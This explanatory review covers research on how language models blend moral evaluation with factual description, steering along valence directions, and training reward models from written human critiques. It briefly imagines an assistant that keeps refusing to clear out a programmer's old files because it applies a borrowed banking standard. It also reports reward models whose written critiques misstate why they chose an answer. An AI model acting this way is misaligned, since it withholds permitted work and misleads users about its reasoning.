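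People judged morality and grammar separately. Forty-one people rated each sentence on both, from −10 to +10, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only r = .05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the correlation was .46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77, although the sentence has no grammatical errors. It rated the grammar of a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to pay for clean water 9.29, although "saving" should be "savings".

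The distortion ran in one direction. Qwen's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (.97) and hardly depended on grammar, but its grammar ratings depended on morality. The price ratings showed the same pattern, and in more models:

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .89 | .15 |
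| Qwen2.5 7B | .45 | .73 | .30 |
| Qwen3 235B | .17 | .53 | .60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | .09 | .46 | .61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | .08 | .28 | .78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | .08 | .04 | .87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .00 | .94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .09 | −.01 | .96 |

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models also showed little or no effect. The amount of mixing was almost unrelated to the number of parameters. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that how companies train them matters more than size.

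The price results are more informative than the grammar results about whether models separate description from evaluation. Morality and good grammar are both kinds of merit, but a watch's retail price is a fact, and moral judgements affected several models' estimates of it. The rating scale may have made this worse. It ran from −10 for objects worth almost nothing to +10 for those worth over a million dollars, and a weak model might treat a minus sign as disapproval.

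Cho and colleagues considered whether the models were just reacting to unusual text, since both crimes and grammatical errors are rare in print. When they used sentences that Qwen2.5 7B predicted about equally well at each level of grammar, the correlation was still .40.

They then computed a moral direction inside the open models from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones, and found grammar and price directions in similar ways. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the positions of the 68 sentences along the moral and grammar directions correlated at .75. Reversing the moral direction while the model rated prices raised the correlation between its ratings and real prices from .20 to as much as .55, depending on the layer. Reversing it in the middle layers also moved grammar ratings closer to people's. Moral ratings got worse, as expected, while ratings of things like the size of animals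 showed no consistent change.

This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other ratings, but weaker evidence that anyone can cleanly remove it. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results, so the researchers used the double version, which reverses the moral signal instead of deleting it. The overlap also changed between layers. Positions along the moral and price directions had a correlation of .37 in an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B and −.80 in a later one, so there isn't one fixed angle to correct for.

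The strongest models in the test date from early 2026, and the best current ones are more capable, so they may well separate prices from morals too. A designer who uses a small, cheap model to read feedback can't assume that it does the same. The problem may also persist in components users never see. Cho and colleagues found it in OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. In OpenAI's, a sentence's position along the grammar direction correlated at .68 with people's moral ratings but only .14 with their grammar ratings.

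### Some mixing is human

A model that connects evaluations with descriptions isn't necessarily making a mistake, because people connect them too. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on scales such as fast–slow and soft–hard. Most of the variation in the ratings fell along three dimensions, which they called evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

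In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared a modern version of those ratings, from 1,750 Americans, with the activations of Llama and Qwen models. They used 360 words and 32 scales, some evaluative, like beautiful–ugly, and others descriptive, like soft–hard. They computed a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. Scales that were correlated in people's ratings tended to have similar directions in the models. In a small Llama model, three dimensions accounted for over 45% of the variation among the 32 directions, compared with about 9% if the directions had been independent. The most important dimension corresponded closely to good versus bad.

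Steering a word along one scale also changed the model's answers on other scales, roughly in proportion to how closely the directions aligned. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" would tend to make the model call it softer. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the larger model may have been harder to steer.

It therefore matters how people respond to the same material. People commonly associate beauty with softness, and a model that had lost this association would understand them less well. But a model that marks down a sentence's grammar because the sentence describes a crime matches no pattern in the human ratings that Cho and colleagues collected. Someone who reads "careless" will probably also imagine an assistant that worked fast, and a model that makes the same guess is not misreading the word. The guess becomes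 a problem if the system stores it as a fact about the session instead of checking the log to see how long the work took.

### Good, true, or just "yes"?

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models judge what is good and what is true along one shared direction, which they call the valence-assent axis.

They gave Qwen2.5 14B statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They recorded the activations just before the answer and found the direction along which these varied most. In a layer a little past the middle, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and predicted the model's answers well (r = .892). The researchers then compared it with two directions that they derived separately:

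- One came from asking the model whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative. The words' positions along the two directions correlated at .964.
- The other came from asking whether statements like "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" were right or wrong. There the correlation was .995.

The directions are less alike than these figures suggest. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the similarity was .556 for valence and .640 for truth, or angles of very roughly 55 and 50 degrees. That is still a lot of overlap, since two random directions in so many dimensions would be almost at right angles. The first figures are higher because the items fall into two groups. If the activations for right statements form one cluster and those for wrong statements another, any direction that leads from one cluster towards the other will rank the items similarly.

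Steering along the axis also changed the model's factual claims. When Lu and colleagues steered it towards a wrong answer, it often invented reasons to support that answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it said that "i" comes before "h". When asked a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences if steered towards "no" and their shared classification if steered towards "yes". All eight models in the study gave more of these consistent but false arguments when steered.

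Another possible explanation is that the axis tracks whether the model is about to say yes. In the main tasks, the favourable answer was also the affirmative one: "support", "positive" or "right". Lu and colleagues took their readings at the last position before the model had to answer, where the coming answer would be expected to show up. Their smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, got 31% of the alphabet questions wrong. Its position on the axis predicted its own answers almost perfectly (.999 on a measure where .5 is guessing) but predicted the correct answers much less well (.719). Lu and colleagues partly accept this explanation, since they use "assent" to mean the model's agreement with a claim and don't expect the axis to matter for a plain calculation such as 3 + 8.

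Some of Lu and colleagues' results don't fit the idea that the axis simply represents yes or no. Steering affected choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" even when there was nothing to agree with, and it had no clear effect on a choice between "apple" and "banana". In their largest model, the axis predicted the truth better than it predicted the model's own answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also gives some reason to think that models can separate truth from the form of a sentence. In early layers, the direction that best separated true from false sentences classified sentences containing a negation the wrong way round. By the middle layers, the main direction worked for sentences with and without a negation. But a negation in the sentence is different from a "no" in the answer, so this doesn't settle how to interpret Lu and colleagues' results.

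Two other studies favour a version of the less exciting explanation. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions labelled "correct" or "safe" mostly track which answer the model already rates as most likely. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations for pairs of wrong answers, using only labels for which of the two the model rated as more likely. On new questions, these classifiers could still pick out correct answers. They also built a steering vector to push a small Gemma model from Google towards correct answers. It worked when the model already favoured the correct answer, but when the model favoured a wrong one, the vector pushed it further towards that wrong answer. The tests included questions about safety, so a designer who finds a "safe" direction may have found only the model's confidence. *Correctness Is a Direction*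 (2026) similarly reports that the standard way of computing a correctness direction picks up "answer-ness" instead.

Neither study tested the valence-assent axis itself. An experimenter could test it with questions where "yes" expresses a negative judgement, such as "Was that reply rude?" Agreeing that the reply was rude should move the activations towards the negative end if the axis tracks evaluation, and towards the positive end if it tracks assent. Capable models routinely answer such questions without confusion, so they must distinguish agreement from approval somewhere, even if one direction encodes much of both.

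### Can people tell which sentences evaluate?

Researchers looking for an "evaluation" direction need examples that people have already sorted into evaluative and non-evaluative. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, found that this sorting is hard. In their study, 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from 22 TED talks, with two students for each talk. An experienced linguist labelled a sample of 440 sentences, and the researchers then gave the task to three language models. The students, the linguist and the models all labelled sentences first as evaluative or not, and then by whether they expressed a feeling, judged someone's conduct or character, or assessed a thing.

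The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Evaluative or not | Feeling | Conduct or character | Thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | .38 | .23 | .19 | .20 |
| Students and the expert | .30 | .25 | .16 | .25 |
| Qwen and the expert | .35 | .40 | .23 | .33 |
| Llama and the expert | .30 | .47 | .23 | .33 |
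| Mistral and the expert | .30 | .37 | .33 | .30 |

All of these are low. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as non-evaluative, and the expert and one of two students found an evaluation in "We have knowledge." Some of the disagreement comes from the study's design, since the students were not native speakers, they didn't meet to resolve differences, and a long sentence can contain several evaluations. A single expert also set the standard for the models. People would surely agree more about "rude" and "forty files" than about whole sentences from a talk.

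Words like "careless" and "rude" mostly belong in the category for conduct and character, which was the hardest one for nearly every pairing. The models found only 16–22% of the sentences that the expert had put in this category, and often labelled the others as feelings. A model that made this mistake with "That was careless" would record that the programmer was upset but miss the criticism of what the assistant did. It might then apologise without changing how it deletes folders.

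### The experiment with "thrifty" and "stingy"

None of these studies separates the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick word's meaning. Cho and colleagues compare different kinds of value, Lu and colleagues compare goodness with truth, and Kozlowski and Boutyline compare whole scales. A more direct test would compare words with similar descriptions but opposite valence, such as "thrifty" and "stingy". Nobody seems to have published such a test on a language model's activations.

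Some papers come close to testing this. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (2020) separated what political phrases refer to from their connotations, using an older kind of word vector. But it defined a word's connotation as the party that used the word most, which is not the same as valence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) deals with pairs like "principled" and "pig-headed", which describe the same firmness in flattering or insulting terms. It treats them as a form of political bias in what models write, but they would also be useful for testing this separation. Finding enough of them would take some work, because most synonyms share a valence. *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations* (2020) found that 67.5% of 2,216 synonym pairs had the same sentiment.

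The experiment could start with words in sets of four:

| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little | thrifty | stingy |
| Spends a lot | generous | extravagant |
| Checks little | efficient | careless |
| Checks a lot | thorough | fussy |

Human raters would first have to confirm that the words in each row describe similar behaviour. The match will never be exact, since people may well assume that a stingy person spends less than a thrifty one. The experimenters should therefore record how large the difference is.

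They would then put each word into the same neutral sentences, such as "Sam is a ___ person", and average the activations. Writing h for the average, they could compare two differences:

h(thrifty) − h(stingy) and h(generous) − h(extravagant)

If the model represents valence separately from spending, both differences should point in nearly the same direction, because the amount of spending roughly cancels out in each. That direction should also work for the other rows, distinguishing "thorough" from "fussy", even though it came only from words about money. If each pair had its own direction, that would fit the inseparabilist view, though that view is about what words mean, not how one model stores them.

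Steering would test whether the separation affects the model's answers. The model reads that Sam is stingy, the experimenters push the activation for "stingy" towards praise, and they ask how much Sam spends and whether his habit is a fault. Only the second answer should change. Half the time, they should ask whether the habit is a merit instead, because a general push towards "yes" would make the model call it both a fault and a merit. If the estimate of Sam's spending also changed, they could compare the change with the gap human raters reported between "thrifty" and "stingy". A similar change would suggest that the model had learned an ordinary human association, while a much larger change would suggest that its evaluation was distorting its description.

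A third question would be whether Sam spends less than he should. On an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's, "stingy" contains a standard for how much is enough, so this answer should change even if the estimate of Sam's spending doesn't. The experimenters would also need sentences about particular occasions, because a direction that works for "Sam is a frugal person" might fail for "Sam was a frugal host", where "frugal" is more likely to be a complaint.

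## Can a system learn from evaluative words without splitting them?

Even if language models store valence and description along separate directions, a system that learns from feedback doesn't have to treat them separately. A new colleague who hears "That was careless" and sees which files are gone may get better at recognising carelessness without listing its features and their weights. Researchers have proposed or built several systems that learn in roughly this way. This work doesn't depend on description and evaluation being inseparable, since a designer may keep "careless" whole just because nobody knows how to divide it properly.

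### Judging first, preferring afterwards

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that a preference only ranks two options. It can record that the programmer would rather have the slower tidy-up than the quick deletion, but not why, so it is little help in predicting what the programmer would want done with an email. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, and that these reasons mostly involve thick concepts such as humour, health and beauty. A system that had learned these concepts could work out preferences about cases it had never seen.

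A tempting shortcut is to make each concept one more feature in a reward function:

R = w₁ × carefulness + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a lot to like in this, but think it falls short in two ways.

One problem is that a reward function gives every option a number, so of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Some choices don't seem to work that way. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If they were equal, an extra $100 in the second country would make moving the better option, but the person would probably be as torn as before. No choice of weights can produce that pattern. The problem is less pressing for a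 coding assistant, since programmers routinely trade checks against time, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades.

The other problem is that the formula leaves out how anyone arrives at the number for "helpfulness". To judge whether an action was helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. Similarly, a reader can judge whether a research paper is novel only by comparing it with what is already known in the field. An observer can't read the results of these procedures directly from a session log, as they could a count of files.

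Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. In the first stage, a separate procedure for each concept scores or ranks the options. The second stage weighs these results in light of the situation, and may leave some options unranked. In the third, the person picks an action that fits the ordering. For the project folder, the first stage would rate the quick deletion as prompt but careless and the slower tidy-up as careful but slow. The second would give more weight to carefulness if the files are irreplaceable and to promptness if they are scratch files.

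This model separates the judgement that the deletion was careless from the decision about how much carelessness matters here. It does not split "careless" itself into a description and an evaluation.

The model's main weakness is that it relies mostly on its evaluation procedures, and nobody has written one for "careless". The procedure for "helpful" also looks a lot like an analysis into parts, since it first estimates the other person's goal and then measures progress towards it. That goal brings an evaluation into the description, much as in Elstein and Hurka's account of courage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the three stages as a model of human decisions and an agenda for research, but report no experiment on it.

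In principle, a system could infer the procedures by working backwards through the stages from people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that choices carry enough information for this, and suggest language models as a partial source because these have learned how people use evaluative words. They considered the models of 2024 too weak at combining concepts to infer the procedures on their own. Current models are much stronger, and developers already use them to evaluate answers directly.

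### Rewarding good critiques

A reward model is trained to score or compare a language model's answers in place of a person. A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. It can call an answer "careless" or "evasive" as a person would, without a designer having to link those words to features.

Developers usually train such a model by rewarding it when it chooses the answer that people preferred. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that with only two answers to choose from, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. In one of their examples, the model correctly prefers one of two answers about the French Revolution, but only because that answer is better organised. It describes both answers as factually correct, although a human critic had rejected the other one for its historical errors.

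On HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and a small model built for the purpose did so in 44%. In mathematics, by contrast, the models almost never reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

Their training method uses the human critiques as follows:

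1. The reward model reads a question and two answers, writes a critique and makes its choice.
2. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, picks out the main arguments in that critique and in the human one, and leaves out minor complaints. It then measures how far they overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra arguments.
3. A wrong choice earns 0. A right choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the overlap is above 0.5.

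The human critique makes the second step much more accurate. On a small sample of 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked only whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with a human one.

Few datasets contain written critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without one. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with the bonus matched the correct preferences 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) They also trained a chatbot with each reward model. Four language models rated the chatbot from the bonus-trained reward model better in 52% of comparisons, the other better in 39%, and the rest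 as ties.

The training also changed the model's vocabulary. Its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the bonus. It used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of more precise criticism. The model may partly be imitating how HelpSteer3's annotators complain, but a model trained only on which answer won would have had no such vocabulary to imitate.

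### Keeping the separate points of a critique

Wang and colleagues still reduce each comparison with a human critique to a yes-or-no bonus. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of what the critic wrote. For each pair of answers, a model called the rubric generator lists between one and five points that a good critique should make, for instance that answer B gets a multiplication wrong. It first learns to do this from 12,000 pairs with human critiques. A second model, the verifier, then checks whether the reward model's critique makes each point correctly, leaves it out or contradicts it. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's score is

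q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a critique makes two points correctly, leaves one out and contradicts another. Its score is 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.57. If it had left out the last point instead of contradicting it, it would have scored 4/6, or about 0.67, so a contradiction lowers the score more than an omission. A correct choice earns 1 plus half the critique's score, and a wrong choice earns 0 however good the critique is.

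The reward model makes eight attempts at each pair. If all eight choose the wrong answer, it retries one of them with the verifier's marks included in the input, but not which answer people preferred.

For another 48,000 pairs, only the preferred answer is known. For these pairs, the rubric generator gets a higher reward when critiques that led to correct choices score higher under its rubrics than critiques that led to wrong ones.

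Li and colleagues trained two small open models this way and compared the results with other methods. The figures are average percentage scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Reward for correct choices only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

In this comparison, turning human critiques into a single bonus made almost no difference, while keeping their separate points helped both models. Some of the improvement may come from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model that turned the critiques into the rubrics the generator learned from.

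Human critiques were also not enough on their own. When Li and colleagues stopped training the rubric generator after it had learned from the critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7, below the score for rewarding correct choices alone. The generator had to keep adjusting its rubrics to fit people's verdicts, so its final standards came partly from what critics wrote and partly from whatever helped predict which answer people preferred.

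To compare the finished model's critiques with human ones, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 break each critique into single evaluative claims. They told it to preserve each claim's polarity (praise or criticism) and any qualifications. "Careless but quick" would become one criticism and one compliment instead of a single middling score. This separates the claims from each other, but the description and evaluation within "careless" stay together.

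Even on pairs that Gemma judged correctly, its claims matched those of human critics with a score of only about 19 out of 100. The matching rules were strict, but the result suggests that the model often reached the same verdicts as people for different reasons.

These studies are good evidence that written criticism contains useful information that a bare preference leaves out, but much weaker evidence that a model has learned any particular thick word, such as "careless". The benchmarks test whether a model picks the answer people preferred in areas such as code, mathematics and creative writing. A model could do well on them and still misjudge which deletions are careless. It also learns from many critics at once, so it may apply the word differently from the programmer it works for.

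### Another meaning of "thick"

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems and institutions such as companies, markets and governments to work from what they call "thick models of value". Such a model is a structured representation that specifies what counts as a value, how values support one another and what justifies them. They hope this structure will distinguish what people care about from passing wants and addictions, represent shared norms, and apply to new situations.

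This isn't quite Williams's sense of "thick". Edelman and colleagues cite his distinction between thick and thin concepts, together with the anthropologists' idea of a thick description, which explains what an activity means to the people involved. But they apply "thick" to a way of representing values. A rulebook that says "Don't be rude" and "Never be careless" is full of thick terms in Williams's sense. For Edelman and colleagues it would be "values-as-text", one of the two approaches they want to replace. (The other is modelling values as preferences.)

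They object that plain text doesn't determine how it will be interpreted. Suppose an assistant is told to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It might give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Each response fits some reading of "helpful". Nobody can tell from the instruction which reading the assistant will adopt, or whether it will adopt the same one next time.

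The most developed example of their alternative is Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would look for ways for the girl to consult mentors she trusts, or to connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements form the links of a graph, and an algorithm uses them to find the values the group considers wisest.

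*What are human values* (2024) reports that the method's creators tried it on a representative sample of 500 Americans. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89% agreed the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. The Meaning Alignment Institute built the first of these graphs with a grant from OpenAI and released the participants' contributions as open data with its report, *OpenAI x DFT*.

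A similar interview about carelessness might produce instructions to notice whether anybody could replace the file, and whether someone who knew about it was available to ask. That would spell out part of what the word means without reducing it to neutral features. The phrase "mentors she trusts" narrows what to look for, but someone still has to judge who deserves the trust.

A drawback of the interview format is that it excludes some answers by design, namely slogans and anything that people want only as a means to something else. For some believers, though, obeying scripture is the value, and an interviewer who keeps asking what lies behind it may record something else. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations people may accept a model's suggestions, which the system then mistakes for the person's own values. The same could happen in an interview that a language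 model conducts.

The evidence also concerns the process more than its effects. People can find a vote fair even when its result is bad, and the method ends once the graph is built, before any assistant acts on it. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with thick models of value.

### Whose carelessness?

A common objection to any model that keeps an evaluative word such as "careless" whole is that the user can't see whose standard the model is applying. If most of the people who wrote its training critiques worked at banks, where deleting anything without written approval is careless, the assistant would constantly refuse to clear out old files for a programmer who runs a one-person company. It would tell the programmer that deleting them would be careless, but not that this standard came from banking.

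In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. They also worry that as researchers replace human annotators with synthetic data and language-model judges, people will lose ways to contest the values that end up in the models.

The objection favours splitting less clearly than it might seem to, because a learner with separate features and weights also applies the standards of whoever chose the features. A user can at least read that learner's weights. With a generative reward model, the user would naturally look to the written critique, which can mislead. Even after EnGRICH's training, about 17% of Gemma's correct choices came with a critique that largely missed the human critic's main arguments. A user who read only those critiques would misunderstand why the model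 made those choices.

One remedy is for the assistant to ask the user what they mean. Edelman and colleagues think that requests for clarification only defer the problem, because a model with no account of what a value is can't tell when it has understood the answer. They are probably right about open questions like "What do you mean by careful?" But a user can give a usable answer to "Do you want to approve every deletion, or only deletions of files with no other copy?" without a theory of value. The limits on asking such specific questions are the user's patience and the assistant's ability to tell which question matters. For example, an assistant that assumed deletions need approval would not ask about it.

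Another remedy is to show the user a set of past or invented cases with the model's verdict on each. This tests what the model does, so it works even if the model's explanations are unreliable. If the model and the user disagree on 10% of cases, the chance that twenty random cases include at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they disagree on 2%, the chance is only 33%, and those rare disagreements may have serious consequences. Choosing borderline or high-stakes cases would help, though someone has to know which cases are borderline. The user may also see a disagreement without understanding its cause. The programmer who sees that the model called a harmless deletion careless may not guess that the missing approval was the reason.

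A designer can also split the word afterwards, only for inspection. The model still judges carelessness as a whole, while a separate tool looks for a simple pattern in its verdicts, such as a few named features with weights. If "no written approval" had a large weight, the programmer would learn about a standard no one had thought to ask about, provided the tool could use approval as a feature. A designer could also keep EnGRICH's rubric generator, which the finished reward model runs without, and show its points to users.

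Such a split could produce a list of written principles instead of numbers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026, not the similarly titled paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) proposes judging learned principles directly, by criteria that include clarity, coherence, fairness and whether people agree on them. A principle could meet all these criteria and still describe the model's behavior poorly, so the designer would also need to check how well it predicts the model's verdicts on new cases.

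Suppose the rule "careless means fewer than two checks" matches 90 of the model's next 100 verdicts. The other ten are worth reading closely because they may be cases where the stakes mattered or where the model made a mistake. A learner that acted on the rule would get the cases where the stakes mattered wrong, and might delete something irreplaceable. If the rule only summarizes the verdicts, its errors can mislead a reader but don't change what the assistant deletes.
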